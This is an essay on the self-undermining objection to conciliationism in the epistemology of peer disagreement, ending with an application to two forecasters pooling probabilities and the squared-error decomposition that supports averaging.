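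A conciliationist could accept the 60%, but Weatherson thinks she would then lose most of the support for her view. The restaurant case makes it plausible that peers should meet halfway, but nobody has the intuition that Apollo should move only a quarter of the way toward Telemachus.

The problem remains even though Apollo only doubts the equal weight view and hasn't rejected it. As Elga argues in a footnote, someone who becomes less sure how to respond to disagreement should respond somewhat differently the next time, and even a small change can lead to an opinion that conciliationism forbids.

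This objection also differs from Dixon's in that it doesn't depend on what philosophers now think. Dixon writes that the inconsistency and instability objections can't arise unless peers first disagree about conciliationism. That is true of anyone who actually receives incompatible instructions, but Christensen points out that a general rule must also give workable advice in possible situations, and there could always be one in which many experts reject conciliationism. If the argument is sound, conciliationism would be false even if every philosopher believed it, and the consensus Christensen hoped for in 2009 would be misleading evidence.

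### From doubting a rule to dropping it

Apollo could more simply lower his credence in the equal weight view to 0.5 and leave his forecast for Ortiz at 50%. He would then have followed the view both times. Christensen concludes that conciliationism alone does not give inconsistent advice.

In *Should we be dogmatically conciliatory?*, Littlejohn (2019) makes the same point about the toasters. A shopper who needs one toaster can't buy only X and also buy only Y, but a thinker can suspend judgment about conciliationism and go on conciliating. Littlejohn borrows a remark from the 19th-century legal philosopher John Austin, that even a good utilitarian doesn't expect a lover to kiss his mistress with the general welfare in mind. Just as the lovers can promote the general welfare without having any opinion about utilitarianism, people can behave as conciliationism requires without believing it.

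To get a contradiction, the critic needs a level-connecting principle, which requires your beliefs to fit your beliefs about which beliefs are rational. The mixing rule in Connie's story is a very specific principle of this kind. The inconsistency argument needs only the weaker idea that a rule for forming beliefs should influence you less when you have good reason to doubt it. That is why Christensen considers it more powerful than the instability argument. A conciliationist can escape Connie's series by rejecting the mixing rule, but she would need to reject much more to escape Elga's argument.

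Weatherson proposed another weak principle in 2007: if you know you aren't justified in thinking that a belief of yours is justified, then you aren't justified in holding it. Apollo's only reason for moving to 50% was the equal weight view. Once he is only half confident of that view, he can't use it to justify thinking that his 50% is justified. Weatherson later became less sure of this principle but still thought that defenders of the equal weight view face a dilemma about principles of this kind.

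Littlejohn distinguishes two ways to read such principles:

- Narrow scope: if you believe that you ought to believe a claim, then you ought to believe it.
- Wide scope: you ought not to combine believing that you ought to believe a claim with failing to believe it.

The narrow version requires you to believe the claim if you think you ought to, even if you're mistaken about that. The wide version only forbids thinking you ought to believe the claim while not believing it, so you can comply by changing either attitude. Apollo could therefore comply by keeping his 50% for Ortiz and becoming confident of the equal weight view again, but that view prohibits this while his friends dispute it. So he still can't satisfy three requirements together: to doubt the equal weight view, to stay at 50%, and not to rely fully on a rule he doubts. The third comes from the level-connecting principle, so this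 shows that conciliationism conflicts with that principle, not that it contradicts itself.

A conciliationist can reject the principle, but she can hardly reject every principle of this kind, because her view depends on first-order import, the idea that doubts about your own reliability should affect your belief about the question. Telemachus's disagreement gives Apollo a reason to doubt that 70% is the rational credence. If beliefs didn't have to fit beliefs about rationality at all, Apollo could admit this doubt and keep his 70%. Weatherson therefore argues that anyone who escapes the inconsistency by separating beliefs from beliefs about rationality loses a main reason for conciliating. Christensen agrees that conciliationism would be unmotivated if such doubts put no pressure on a person's beliefs.

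That still leaves room for a principle that holds in ordinary disputes but not in disputes about such principles, and some conciliationists have tried to find one. They need to explain why the exception isn't just a convenient way to save their view.

### When a peer denies being a peer

Gausselin, in *Conciliationism and the Peer-Undermining Problem*, argues that conciliationists would face an inconsistency even if they could settle every dispute about conciliationism. He credits Mulligan with noticing the underlying puzzle in 2015. Tom has good reason to consider Jimmy his peer, but Jimmy tells him, "I'm not your intellectual equal." Suppose Tom is 90% confident that Jimmy is his peer, and Jimmy is only 10% confident of it. Tom also has reason to consider Jimmy a peer on the subject of Jimmy's abilities, so under the equal weight view he should drop to 50%. But then he no longer believes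 that Jimmy is his peer, which was his reason for giving weight to Jimmy's opinion.

Gausselin turns this puzzle into an inconsistency by adding an ordinary dispute. Tom and Jimmy spend a summer studying internalism, roughly the theory that whether a belief is justified depends only on what is in the thinker's mind. Tom concludes that internalism is false. Jimmy concludes that it is true, and Tom suspends judgment. The next day, Jimmy tells him that he isn't Tom's equal and that Tom should ignore his opinions. Tom now has three instructions:

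- If Jimmy is a peer, Tom should not believe that internalism is false.
- If Jimmy is not a peer, Tom should go back to believing that internalism is false.
- Because Jimmy is a peer, Tom should take his word that he isn't one.

As in the toaster example, Tom has to trust a source that directs him to stop trusting it. The argument again needs a level-connecting principle, because Tom's new opinion of Jimmy has to affect what he thinks about internalism.

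Gausselin argues that conciliationism can still apply after Tom stops believing that Jimmy is his peer, because it depends on whether Tom has good evidence that Jimmy is a peer, not on what Tom believes. Otherwise, people could avoid conciliating by deciding that nobody who disagrees with them is a peer. Gausselin stipulates that Jimmy is Tom's equal and that Jimmy's modesty is misleading.

Conciliationism can also undermine itself less directly. A friend you consider a peer might argue that people's evidence and abilities are too complicated to compare, so nobody can rationally regard anyone as a peer. If you gave her argument enough weight to suspend judgment about peerhood in general, you would also suspend judgment about whether she is your peer.

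Gausselin thinks the usual replies to the self-undermining objection can't solve this, because they all rely on something special about disputes over conciliationism:

- Some conciliationists exempt their view from its own advice, on the grounds that a basic rule has to endorse itself. But whether Jimmy is a peer is an ordinary factual question, and people shouldn't be dogmatic about it. A friend can be a good judge when sober and a bad one when drunk.
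- Others give priority to advice about which rule to follow. But Tom isn't choosing between rules. He has one rule and doesn't know whether it applies to Jimmy.
- Christensen has more recently allowed people to hold a credence that they consider irrational, as long as they still have reason to think it accurate. But to doubt that Jimmy is a peer is to doubt that he is accurate, so this reason is gone.

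Gausselin's problem does differ from Elga's, but it seems less threatening. According to Gausselin, Aleks Knoks has pointed out that similar puzzles arise whenever someone's testimony implies that they are unreliable. Gausselin replies that the deeper trouble is the conflicting instructions, but they conflict only if Tom has to treat Jimmy both as a full peer and as no peer at all. If Jimmy's remark is evidence about his abilities, Tom now has weaker evidence that Jimmy is a peer and should concede less. Suppose Tom gave internalism 20% and Jimmy gave it 80%. Tom should move to 50% if Jimmy is a peer and stay at 20% if Jimmy's opinion is worthless. If he considers these equally likely, he can settle on 35% (own arithmetic). Elga's 2007 rule also leads to a single answer, because Tom would ask beforehand how likely internalism is, supposing that Jimmy will both disagree and call himself a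 poor judge. Tom may have trouble answering that question, but he doesn't have to hold two credences at once.

### How far do the objections spread?

Elga's argument also applies to the many critics of conciliationism who hold that you should move a little toward a peer who disagrees, but much less than halfway. If disagreement should lower their confidence in other claims at all, it should presumably lower their confidence in their own theory of disagreement, which should then change how they respond to the next dispute. Weintraub (2023), in *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?*, lists only two views that are entirely safe: the right-reasons view, and absolute steadfastness, on which a disagreement never requires anyone to change an opinion.

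Christensen tests the argument on a principle he calls Minimal Humility. Suppose you have thought about a complicated question for ten minutes and reached an answer. You then learn that many people, most of them smarter than you, have thought about it long and hard, and that all of them independently reached the opposite answer. According to Minimal Humility, you should become less confident in yours. This principle is much weaker than conciliationism, and it is hard to see how anyone could reasonably object to it.

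But someone could reach Minimal Humility itself after ten minutes' thought and then learn that many smarter people have all rejected it. Minimal Humility would require her to become less confident in it. By a level-connecting principle, she should then rely on it less when she faces unanimous opposition on other questions, although it still requires her to become less confident in her answers to them. Elga's argument would therefore refute Minimal Humility along with conciliationism.

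Bryan Frances, whom Christensen quotes, describes the rules at risk as those that require people to withhold belief in a claim when their belief in it meets certain conditions. If someone's belief in such a rule can also meet those conditions, the rule can require that person to withhold belief in the rule itself. Frances thinks that some rule of this form is probably true, so the objection is probably flawed.

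A rule can undermine itself even if it isn't about disagreement. Christensen imagines learning that brainwashers with highly reliable techniques gave you one of your philosophical opinions, and that a drug made you easier to brainwash and more confident in the result. You should surely become less confident in that opinion. But brainwashers could also give you the opinion that people should distrust beliefs produced by brainwashing. If you learned that they had, a general rule of distrusting such beliefs would require you to doubt the rule itself.

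The four objections differ in scope. Dixon's depends on an actual dispute. Minimal Humility counts against itself only when many smarter people unanimously reject it, and they don't, so his argument doesn't prevent people from believing it now. The instability objection affects only people who accept something like the mixing rule. The peer-undermining problem could affect any rule for trusting a source that can comment on its own reliability, such as a witness who warns the police that he often misremembers. Elga's argument applies most widely, because it requires only an imaginary dispute.

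Weintraub warns that conciliationists can't dismiss the argument just because it also threatens other principles. Someone still has to find the faulty step. That is a fair demand, but the fact that the argument applies so widely is evidence that one of its steps is faulty. Christensen describes a doctor who is confident in a diagnosis and then learns that she is severely sleep-deprived, on drugs that distort her judgment, and emotionally involved with the patient. She also learns that many sober colleagues reached a different diagnosis from the same symptoms and tests. If Elga's argument is sound, no correct general rule requires her to become less confident in response, unless the rule makes an exception for itself. On the right-reasons view, she may stay as confident as before if her original diagnosis was in fact well supported, but she has to decide how to treat the patient without knowing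 whether it was.

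## Can conciliationism be defended against the self-undermining objection?

Elga accepted that unrestricted conciliationism is inconsistent, so he defended a partially conciliatory view. On this view, you should move toward your peers' opinions on almost every subject, but not on how to respond to disagreement. On that subject, you should be completely certain that the partially conciliatory view is right, however many peers reject it. Other conciliationists have tried to avoid this exception by accepting that ideals of rationality can conflict, by reinterpreting what conciliationism requires, or by following it without believing it.

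### Exempting the view from its own advice

Elga argues that his exception isn't special pleading, though it looks like it. Christensen quotes his claim that any fundamental rule, meaning one whose application no other rule governs, must be dogmatic about its own correctness. A fundamental rule that sometimes required you to follow a rival rule would give incompatible instructions. Suppose *Consumer Reports* recommended one toaster but also told readers to follow a competing magazine that recommended another. Readers couldn't follow both pieces of advice, and a magazine that rates ratings magazines can avoid this problem only by never recommending a competitor over itself. The exception therefore applies to every fundamental rule, including rules that have nothing to do with disagreement.

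Christensen grants that this largely answers the charge of special pleading, but he objects that nobody has good enough grounds for the certainty Elga requires. To reach Elga's view, a philosopher has to weigh the arguments for conciliating in general, then the argument that conciliationism is inconsistent, and then the argument for the exception. This is the same kind of difficult thinking she does about other philosophical questions, where she admits she often makes mistakes, and nothing about the topic of disagreement makes her more reliable there.

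She could say instead that she was lucky this time, but if she gets disputed questions in philosophy right only 60% of the time, she can hardly be 100% sure that she got this one right. She could also point out that the arguments really do support Elga's view. However, anyone who has judged the evidence correctly could make the same point in any dispute, and conciliationists consider it question-begging in every other case.

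Christensen also doubts that a fundamental rule has to be dogmatic. A single rule that specified the best response to every possible situation would be enormously complicated, and even someone who stated it correctly would find that many skilled epistemologists rejected it. She should then have some doubt that she had every detail right, which means the correct rule would prescribe some doubt about itself. This is plausible, but it brings back the inconsistency that Elga was trying to avoid, so Christensen needs another way to deal with it.

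According to *Conciliatory Reasoning, Self-Defeat, and Abstract Argumentation* (Dixon and Knoks, 2023), the philosopher John Pittard defends the exception by appeal to deference. Suppose Connie is a conciliationist and Steadman holds a steadfast view. If Connie loses confidence in conciliationism because Steadman rejects it, she moves toward his conclusion by a kind of reasoning that he considers mistaken. If she reasons as he does, she will keep her own conclusion. She can't defer to both his belief and his reasoning, so she may reasonably refuse to give up conciliationism.

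Pittard has found a real difference between this dispute and others. When Connie and Steadman disagree about a restaurant bill, she can move toward his answer without using a method he rejects in arithmetic. But Dixon reports two criticisms. Blessenohl (2015) argues that the exception is still arbitrary, because the reasons for conciliating don't justify this sort of deference, and that it sometimes leads to inconsistency. Weintraub thinks Pittard's proposal is closer in spirit to the steadfast view. These criticisms seem right. Connie originally conciliated because Steadman's disagreement suggested that she had made a mistake, and it suggests this just as strongly when they disagree about conciliationism, whether or not she can also reason in the way he prefers.

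Tomas Bogardus defends a simpler exception. He thinks we can see directly that the equal weight view is true, so disagreement can't undermine it. But Dixon points out that many philosophers, including some who accept the view, deny that its truth is obvious. Someone who relies on what seems obvious to her also has no answer to an equally capable person who finds the opposite obvious.

### When ideals conflict

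Christensen replied in 2013 that conciliationism combines two ideals of rational belief, which sometimes conflict: taking evidence of your own mistakes seriously, and fitting your beliefs to what you think the evidence supports. They usually work together. For example, Steadman's disagreement gives Connie reason to think that she overestimated the arguments for her view, and she lowers her confidence to match.

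The two ideals conflict when peers dispute conciliationism itself. In Weatherson's baseball example, the equal weight view requires Apollo to put the chance that David Ortiz will play at 50%, but his doubts about that view push him toward 60%. If he stays at 50%, he disregards his doubts about the rule, but if he moves to 60%, he takes Telemachus's disagreement less seriously than the rule requires. On Christensen's account, Apollo has to fall short of one ideal, but this doesn't show that either ideal is mistaken. Similarly, if you promise to be in two places at once, you will break a promise, but it is still true that you should keep your promises.

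Christensen argues that such conflicts arise even when nobody disputes conciliationism. Suppose someone correctly proves a truth of logic, then hears from an expert logician that it isn't one, and perhaps also learns that she was drugged while working on the proof. Standard probability theory requires a credence of 100% in every logical truth, but she would be unreasonable to stay certain. If she lowers her credence to 80%, she responds sensibly to the warning but breaks the laws of probability. So a theory that accounts for human error may have to allow for conflicting ideals anyway.

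This defense makes the theory of rational belief less tidy. Christensen doubts that any simple formula describes the best response when ideals conflict. He thinks philosophers can still study each ideal separately, for instance by working out what logic requires of people who have no reason to doubt themselves. He also considers the worry that anyone caught in a contradiction could blame it on conflicting ideals. He replies that these conflicts arise only when people reflect critically on their own thinking.

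This seems to be a good answer to the inconsistency objection, which assumes that correct principles can always be followed together. The logic example gives us a reason to doubt that. But the answer doesn't settle whether Apollo should choose 50% or 60%. Christensen says that violating the second ideal is sometimes better and sometimes worse, and he offers no general way to tell which.

By 2021, in *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty*, Christensen had changed his mind about whether there is a conflict. (An akratic belief is one you hold while thinking you ought not to.) Knoks reports that Christensen now thinks it can be rational to hold a belief while doubting that it is rational, and that someone in Apollo's position needn't violate any ideal. Suppose Apollo doesn't know which theory of disagreement is correct, but knows that baseball fans like him and Telemachus make more accurate forecasts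 when they average. His philosophical doubts then give him no reason to expect 60% to be more accurate than 50%. A critic could answer that what Apollo knows about averaging is more evidence for 50%, so he has little reason to doubt that 50% is rational.

Dixon notes that Weintraub has argued that this later defense also fails. The defense does at least identify the step it rejects, the principle that your beliefs must always fit your beliefs about rationality. But Weatherson worries that, without this principle, Apollo could also have kept his original 70%. The natural answer is that Telemachus's disagreement made Apollo doubt that 70% was accurate, whereas the philosophers' disagreement concerns only whether 50% is rational. That answer works only if people can separate questions about accuracy from questions about rationality.

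On Dixon's reading, the 2021 paper also concedes that conciliationists can't now justifiably believe their view. It treats this as part of a general problem, because philosophers are not very reliable at answering philosophical questions. Connie may regard Steadman as a peer because of his record of being right in philosophy, but Dixon cites Thomas Grundmann's objection that if philosophers can't tell which answers are right, they can't tell who has a good record either. Connie could perhaps rely on Kelly's conditions instead, and ask whether Steadman is as well read and as careful as she is. She would then have to assume that philosophers who are equally well read and careful are about equally reliable, even if neither she nor Steadman is very reliable.

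### Reinterpreting what the view requires

Knoks uses an example he calls Double Disagreement to compare several replies. A philosopher has concluded that people have free will and that conciliationism is correct. Her friend Milo, a metaphysician, disputes the first conclusion, and her friend Evelyn, an epistemologist, disputes the second. She considers them both her peers. Should she give up conciliationism, and if she does, should she still give up her belief in free will?

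Elga and Pittard would have her keep conciliationism and give up her belief in free will, while Jonathan Matheson would have her do the reverse. He treats conciliationism as a claim about how disagreement affects your evidence, and holds that you should believe whatever your total evidence supports. Evelyn's dissent is evidence against conciliationism, and once the philosopher's evidence no longer supports that view, she has less reason to treat Milo's dissent as evidence against free will. This avoids the contradiction because what she should believe depends on her evidence in each case, not on a rule she must always obey.

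A drawback of this reply is that people who know that philosophers dispute conciliationism can no longer use it as a guide. Two equally capable people could learn of the same disagreement, and the one who had read less philosophy would have to concede more. Matheson could accept this, since the two people have different evidence. But conciliationists usually want to advise people who have read the literature too.

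Littlejohn thinks people can conciliate while suspending judgment about conciliationism, and so would let the philosopher give up both beliefs. Knoks reads this as placing the burden of proof on critics, who have to explain what is wrong with the combination. Their explanation is that she gives up her belief in free will because of a rule she no longer accepts. Knoks tries to show in detail why her response can be reasonable anyway.

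Knoks uses default logic, a formal system for rules that allow exceptions. If you know that Tweety is a bird, you can conclude by default that it flies. If you then learn that Tweety is a penguin, a second rule excludes the first, and you drop the conclusion. In his model, you may accept a claim by default if your best reasoning supports it. If a peer disagrees, an exclusion rule requires you to set that reasoning aside. For example, the diner in the restaurant accepts $43 until her friend announces $45.

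In Double Disagreement, the exclusion rule applies only if the philosopher accepts conciliationism, which creates a loop. If she accepts it, Evelyn's disagreement requires her to set aside her reasoning for it. But then she no longer accepts conciliationism, so nothing requires her to set the reasoning aside. In default logic, a claim follows if every acceptable set of rules supports it. The loop leaves no acceptable set, so the condition is trivially met and every claim follows, including contradictory ones.

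Knoks solves this with abstract argumentation theory, which treats chains of reasoning as arguments that can defeat one another. Four arguments matter here.

| Argument | Reasoning | What it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Free will | Her own reasoning supports free will. | Nothing |
| Conciliationism | Her own reasoning supports conciliationism. | Nothing |
| Milo | Conciliationism is correct and Milo disagrees, so she should set aside her reasoning about free will. | Free will |
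| Evelyn | Conciliationism is correct and Evelyn disagrees, so she should set aside her reasoning about conciliationism. | Conciliationism, Milo and itself |

A set of arguments is acceptable if no member defeats itself or another member, and if the set defeats every outside argument that defeats one of its members. The philosopher should accept the largest such set.

The Evelyn argument defeats itself, so it can't belong to any acceptable set. It also defeats the conciliationism argument and the Milo argument, and no other argument defeats it, so those two are unacceptable as well. The free will argument could be acceptable only if an acceptable argument defeated the Milo argument, but only the Evelyn argument does. The philosopher therefore accepts none of the four arguments and gives up both beliefs, although she still accepts that the two disagreements are genuine.

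This advice is consistent, even though the model represents an extreme form of conciliationism. It also partly explains why she may give up her belief in free will without accepting conciliationism. She doesn't accept the Milo argument, but she has no acceptable answer to it. If the model discarded self-defeating arguments at the start, she would keep conciliationism and still give up her belief in free will, so the verdict on free will doesn't depend on how the model treats such arguments.

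Knoks thinks the advice still looks odd because the story leaves out how confident she is in each piece of reasoning. In a fuller version of the model, an argument is only as strong as its weakest step, and a weaker argument can't defeat a stronger one. If all the steps are equally strong, she gives up both beliefs, as before. But suppose she orders her conclusions like this, from least to most confident:

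1. Her disagreement with Evelyn is genuine.
2. Conciliationism is correct.
3. People have free will.
4. Her disagreement with Milo is genuine.

The Evelyn argument is now too weak to defeat the conciliationism argument, so the reasoner keeps conciliationism. The Milo argument depends on conciliationism, which she trusts less than her reasoning about free will, so she keeps her belief in free will too. Knoks considers this sensible, because it would be foolish to give up a view because of one she is less sure of.

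That makes conciliationism much less demanding. The philosopher keeps her belief partly because she is very confident in her reasoning about free will. But Milo disputes that reasoning, and under the independence principle she can't use it against him. Knoks recognizes that his view may look conciliatory in name only, though he rejects the charge. In his model, an argument either defeats another completely or has no effect on it. The model shows that a conciliatory rule can apply to itself without contradiction, but it can't determine how far a probability should move.

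### Following the view without believing it

Frances suggests following a conciliatory principle while withholding judgment about it. He doesn't believe his principle is exactly true, but he thinks it is close to an important truth, and closer than the steadfast view is. That is enough to use it as a rule of thumb, just as an engineer can design a bridge with Newton's laws while knowing they are only approximately correct.

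But engineers agree that Newton's laws are close to the truth. Christensen objects that steadfast philosophers think their own view is closer to the truth than conciliationism, so Frances's peers dispute his weaker belief too. Even if they all came to share it, the inconsistency argument needs only a possible situation in which they don't. Frances could retreat to a still weaker belief, such as that following conciliationism usually does little harm. His opponents might accept that, but it would give him little reason to prefer conciliationism to a steadfast rule that also usually does little harm.

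Will Fleisher proposes a kind of commitment to a theory that does not require believing it. Dixon describes this attitude, "endorsement", as one that researchers can take to a theory while they develop and defend it. Suppose five theories are equally likely and exactly one is true. Each researcher working on one of them should think it is 80% likely to be false. Yet the field will probably do better if someone works on each theory than if everyone waits for one to become believable. Fleisher thinks conciliationists can endorse their view for the same reason, while they look for new arguments that might produce a consensus.

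Dixon replies that steadfast philosophers probably deny that anyone should pursue conciliationism, because they believe it is false. This doesn't follow, since a biologist can be sure that a colleague's hypothesis is wrong and still be glad that someone is testing it.

Dixon's better evidence comes from Lara Buchak and Elizabeth Jackson, who think researchers can stay committed to a theory by believing it, even when they give it a low credence. In Jackson's example, taken from the philosopher Martin Smith, a reliable witness says a bus from the Blue Bus fleet hit a pedestrian. You then learn that the fleet runs only 5% of the local buses. If the witness identifies fleets correctly 80% of the time and is equally good with every fleet, the chance that it was a Blue Bus is only about 17% (own arithmetic). Jackson thinks you may still believe the witness, because the statistic about the fleet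 lowers the probability but doesn't undermine the testimony. She would likewise allow conciliationists to believe conciliationism while lowering their credence in it.

Dixon thinks this is really a steadfast view, since it lets people keep a belief that a peer disputes. He also argues against Fleisher that, because peers disagree about whether belief or endorsement is the right attitude to a disputed theory, a conciliationist can't justifiably believe that endorsing her view is rational. Dixon concedes that this doesn't rule out endorsing it. It means only that she can't be confident of Fleisher's explanation of why she may.

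Fleisher's appeal to endorsement explains why philosophers may go on working on conciliationism, but not why anyone should follow it. If Connie endorses conciliationism, she has a reason to write papers defending it. But her endorsement doesn't give her a reason to lower her confidence when someone disputes her share of a bill, because the benefits of dividing up research have nothing to do with how accurate her arithmetic is.

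### Is every reply self-defeating?

Dixon thinks that all these replies fail for the same reason. By a conciliationist's own standards, a reply can defend the view only if her peers don't dispute the reply. But philosophers almost always dispute one another's arguments, including the replies to this objection. For example, Christensen rejects Elga's exception, and Elga's critics deny that the view was inconsistent in the first place. Dixon concludes that every reply, including future ones, will almost certainly fail.

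A conciliationist could answer the objection by denying that she knows who her peers are. If peers are too hard to identify, the dispute about conciliationism doesn't require her to give it up, but few other disputes would require her to give up anything either. She might instead stop regarding steadfast philosophers as peers once they have responded to the first dispute in a way she considers irrational. Dixon answers that a flat-Earther could dismiss his critics by the same method. The method also seems to violate the independence principle.

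Dixon's argument is weaker against conciliationists who use credences. If a peer disputes a reply, Connie should be less confident in it, but she can still give it some chance of being sound. If she gives each of four independent replies a 20% chance, the chance that at least one is sound is about 59% (own arithmetic). Real replies overlap, so the figure would be lower if they tend to fail together. Still, Dixon can't show that the objection has no answer just by showing that each answer is doubtful.

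The same is true of conciliationism itself. Dixon considers someone who is 90% confident in it and meets a peer who is 50% confident. If they split the difference, both end up at 70%, which may be enough for belief on some thresholds. Dixon replies that such cases are unusual, because so many philosophers reject the view outright. That seems fair, but the average depends on how opinions are distributed. If seven philosophers are at 90% and three are at 10%, the average is 66%. If they are evenly divided between 90% and 10%, it is 50% (own arithmetic). Both averages are too low to justify confident belief in conciliationism, but are compatible with taking it seriously.

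Dixon argues for the stronger conclusion that everyone should disbelieve conciliationism. He adds the principle that you should disbelieve a theory if you aren't justified in believing it and are justified in thinking that you almost certainly never will be. He distinguishes this principle from the claim that researchers must abandon any theory they can't yet believe, which he agrees would be bad for science.

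The further principle seems to be false. Nobody is justified in believing that the number of hairs on Napoleon's head when he died was even, or that it was odd, and almost certainly nobody ever will be. We should suspend judgment about both claims, since disbelieving both would guarantee a mistake. Dixon could restrict his principle to theories, but it would face the same problem with the steadfast view, which is close to a flat denial of conciliationism. By a conciliationist's standards, the steadfast view is just as disputed as conciliationism and just as likely to remain so. The principle would then require her to disbelieve both views, although one of them must be true.

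A conciliationist should also expect her peers to dispute Dixon's argument. By the standard he applies to everyone else, she should then suspend judgment about whether all the replies fail. This leaves her undecided about conciliationism, which doesn't vindicate the view but falls short of Dixon's conclusion that it is probably false. His original, more modest argument survives, which is that she can't be highly confident in conciliationism while informed peers are deeply divided about it.

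A conciliationist can also argue that the inconsistency comes from first-order import, the principle that evidence about your reliability bears on how confident you should be in your conclusions. That principle isn't specific to disagreement, since it is also why the sleep-deprived doctor should doubt her diagnosis. A philosopher could define "rational" so that such evidence never counts, and then call the doctor's undiminished confidence rational. Christensen replies that the philosopher would still have to explain what is wrong with that confidence, and that the same problem would arise for whatever term replaced "rational."

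Conciliationists still have a problem even though other views share it, and someone who rejects first-order import altogether can still use the objection against them. But philosophers who want Connie to move only slightly toward Steadman face the inconsistency too, so to defend their view they have to attack the independence principle or the claim that his opinion deserves equal weight.

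## Does the objection change what an AI forecaster should report?

Suppose Ana accepts that she can't be sure of conciliationism while many good philosophers reject it. She gives it a credence of two-thirds, the resting point in Weiner's example, and gives the other third to the steadfast view. If conciliationism is right, and she and Ben use the linear pool, she should report 10.5%. If the steadfast view is right, she may keep her 20%. She can weight the two answers by her credence in each view, and Ben can do the same if he shares her doubts:

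- Ana: (2/3 × 10.5%) + (1/3 × 20%) ≈ 13.7%
- Ben: (2/3 × 10.5%) + (1/3 × 1%) ≈ 7.3% (own arithmetic)

So the objection changes Ana's forecast, but not by much. However strongly they doubt conciliationism, Ana's forecast will end up between 10.5% and 20%, and Ben's between 1% and 10.5%. Every 10 percentage points of doubt raise Ana's forecast by slightly less than one point. She would still have to give a forecast, and no amount of doubt would raise it to 50%.

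The choice of pooling formula affects Ana's forecast more than her doubt about conciliationism does, unless her credence in conciliationism is below about 40%. At a credence of two-thirds, her doubt adds 3.2 percentage points to the 10.5% she gets from the linear pool, while switching to the geometric pool would subtract 5.7. If she used the geometric pool and kept her doubt, she would report about 9.9%, which is still below 10.5% (own arithmetic).

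The 13.7% also depends on which rival view she has in mind. If it is the right-reasons view, and she thinks the evidence is equally likely to support 20% or 1%, its recommendation averages 10.5%, so her doubts make no difference (own arithmetic).

The calculation uses the mixing rule that Christensen criticizes in Connie's case, where more confidence in conciliationism led her to lower her credence in it. Ana doesn't face that problem, because the more confident she is in conciliationism, the closer she moves to the figure it recommends. But Christensen reports that a closely related principle, Rational Reflection, has more dramatic problems, and that Elga has tried to repair that principle in unpublished work. If Ana rejects the mixing rule, she can follow conciliationism while doubting it, and report 10.5%.

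### Should Ana and Ben conciliate again?

After adjusting for their doubts, Ana and Ben are still 6.3 percentage points apart, and they still consider each other peers. If they apply the same calculation to their new forecasts, they get 11.6% and 9.4%. Repeating it gives 10.9% and 10.1%. Each round shrinks the gap to about a third of its size, so both forecasts approach 10.5% (own arithmetic).

This result is suspicious because their doubts about conciliationism no longer affect the answer. If they had given it only a 10% chance, each round would leave nine-tenths of the gap. They would need 22 rounds to come within a point of 10.5% (own arithmetic), but they would still end up acting as if they were certain of conciliationism.

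Ana mistakenly treats the second gap as a new disagreement. She already knew Ben's forecast and his credence in conciliationism, so she could have calculated his 7.3% before he announced it. His announcement gives her no further evidence, like the continued dissent of Elga's stubborn friend. She also replaces 20% with 13.7% as the steadfast forecast, though on the steadfast view she should keep the forecast she reached from the evidence, which is still 20%. However often she weighs 10.5% against 20%, she gets 13.7%.

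A second meeting could still be useful if Ben said something Ana couldn't have predicted. If he came back with 15%, for example, she would have reason to think he had found a fault in his earlier reasoning. Schneider and Schramm cite studies in which discussion improved human experts' calibration (how well their stated probabilities match how often the events occur), even though the experts had the same background material. Ana and Ben might gain something similar by going through their reasons again, but not by repeatedly averaging the same two numbers.

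### A reason to average that needs no agreement among philosophers

Ana can also set the theory of disagreement aside and ask how well an average would score. Call the two forecasts p and q, their mean m, and the outcome x, which is 1 if a catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. If d is half the gap between the forecasts, then p = m + d and q = m − d. Their squared errors are:

- (p − x)² = (m − x)² + 2d(m − x) + d²
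- (q − x)² = (m − x)² − 2d(m − x) + d²

When you average the two lines, the middle terms cancel:

- average squared error = (m − x)² + d²

The first term on the right is the squared error of the mean, and d² is the variance between the two forecasts. The forecasters' average squared error therefore exceeds the squared error of their mean by exactly that variance. For Ana and Ben, d is 0.095 and d² is 0.009025 (own arithmetic):

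| Outcome | Ana's error | Ben's error | Average of the two | Error of 10.5% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 0.02005 | 0.011025 | 0.009025 |
| Catastrophe | 0.64 | 0.9801 | 0.81005 | 0.801025 | 0.009025 |

Steadfast philosophers and conciliationists must both accept this identity, so Ana can rely on it without believing conciliationism. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves the identity for any number of forecasters with any weights.

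Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, extend the idea to other ways of scoring. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Each proper rule has a matching way to pool forecasts that gives the largest guaranteed improvement over picking a forecaster at random, and the improvement is the same whatever the outcome. The linear pool matches the Brier score, and the geometric pool matches the logarithmic score.

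The guarantee can fail if the match is wrong. If a catastrophe occurs, the geometric pool's 4.8% forecast has a squared error of about 0.907, worse than Ana and Ben's average of 0.810 (own arithmetic). *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) makes the same point about forecasts by language models. It supports averaging log-odds, as the geometric pool does, with test results rather than a proof.

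Neyman and Roughgarden describe the choice of scoring rule as a value judgment. The logarithmic score treats 1% and 0.1% as very different forecasts, while the Brier score treats them as nearly the same. People who care about the difference between small risks and tiny ones therefore have some reason to prefer the logarithmic score and the geometric pool that goes with it.

### Is Ana just a random member of the pair?

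The identity compares the mean's score with the forecasters' average score, not with the better forecaster's score. On a single yes-or-no question, the mean never scores better than the better of two different forecasts, because the outcome counts as 0 or 1 and the better forecast is closer to it than the mean is. If there is no catastrophe, Ben will score better than the mean, and if there is one, Ana will.

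The mean of two forecasters' probabilities can be more accurate over several questions than either forecaster. Suppose two events both happen. One forecaster gave them 90% and 50%, and the other gave them 50% and 90%. Each forecaster has an average squared error of 0.13, while the mean forecast of 70% on each question has an average squared error of 0.09 (own arithmetic).

*Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a LessWrong essay, argues that the identity is no reason for modesty. It is a tautology that would hold even if you used the experts' body weights as forecasts of the oil price. It also depends on squaring the errors. The essay imagines a professor who deducts the square root of each student's error from their grade. If the students all missed in the same direction, they would lose more points on average by averaging their answers. Ana and Ben always miss in the same direction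 too, so under this penalty a forecast of 10.5% would lose more points than they lose on average, whatever happened (own arithmetic).

The square-root penalty doesn't seriously weaken the case for averaging, though, because it isn't proper. Ana believes 20% but would expect the smallest penalty from reporting 0%. The essay's better point is that someone who keeps her own opinion isn't a random member of the group. Ana intends to keep 20% because she thinks it is right, not to toss a coin between her forecast and Ben's. If she and Ben each fully trust their own forecasts, each should expect moving to 10.5% to increase their squared error by 0.009025.

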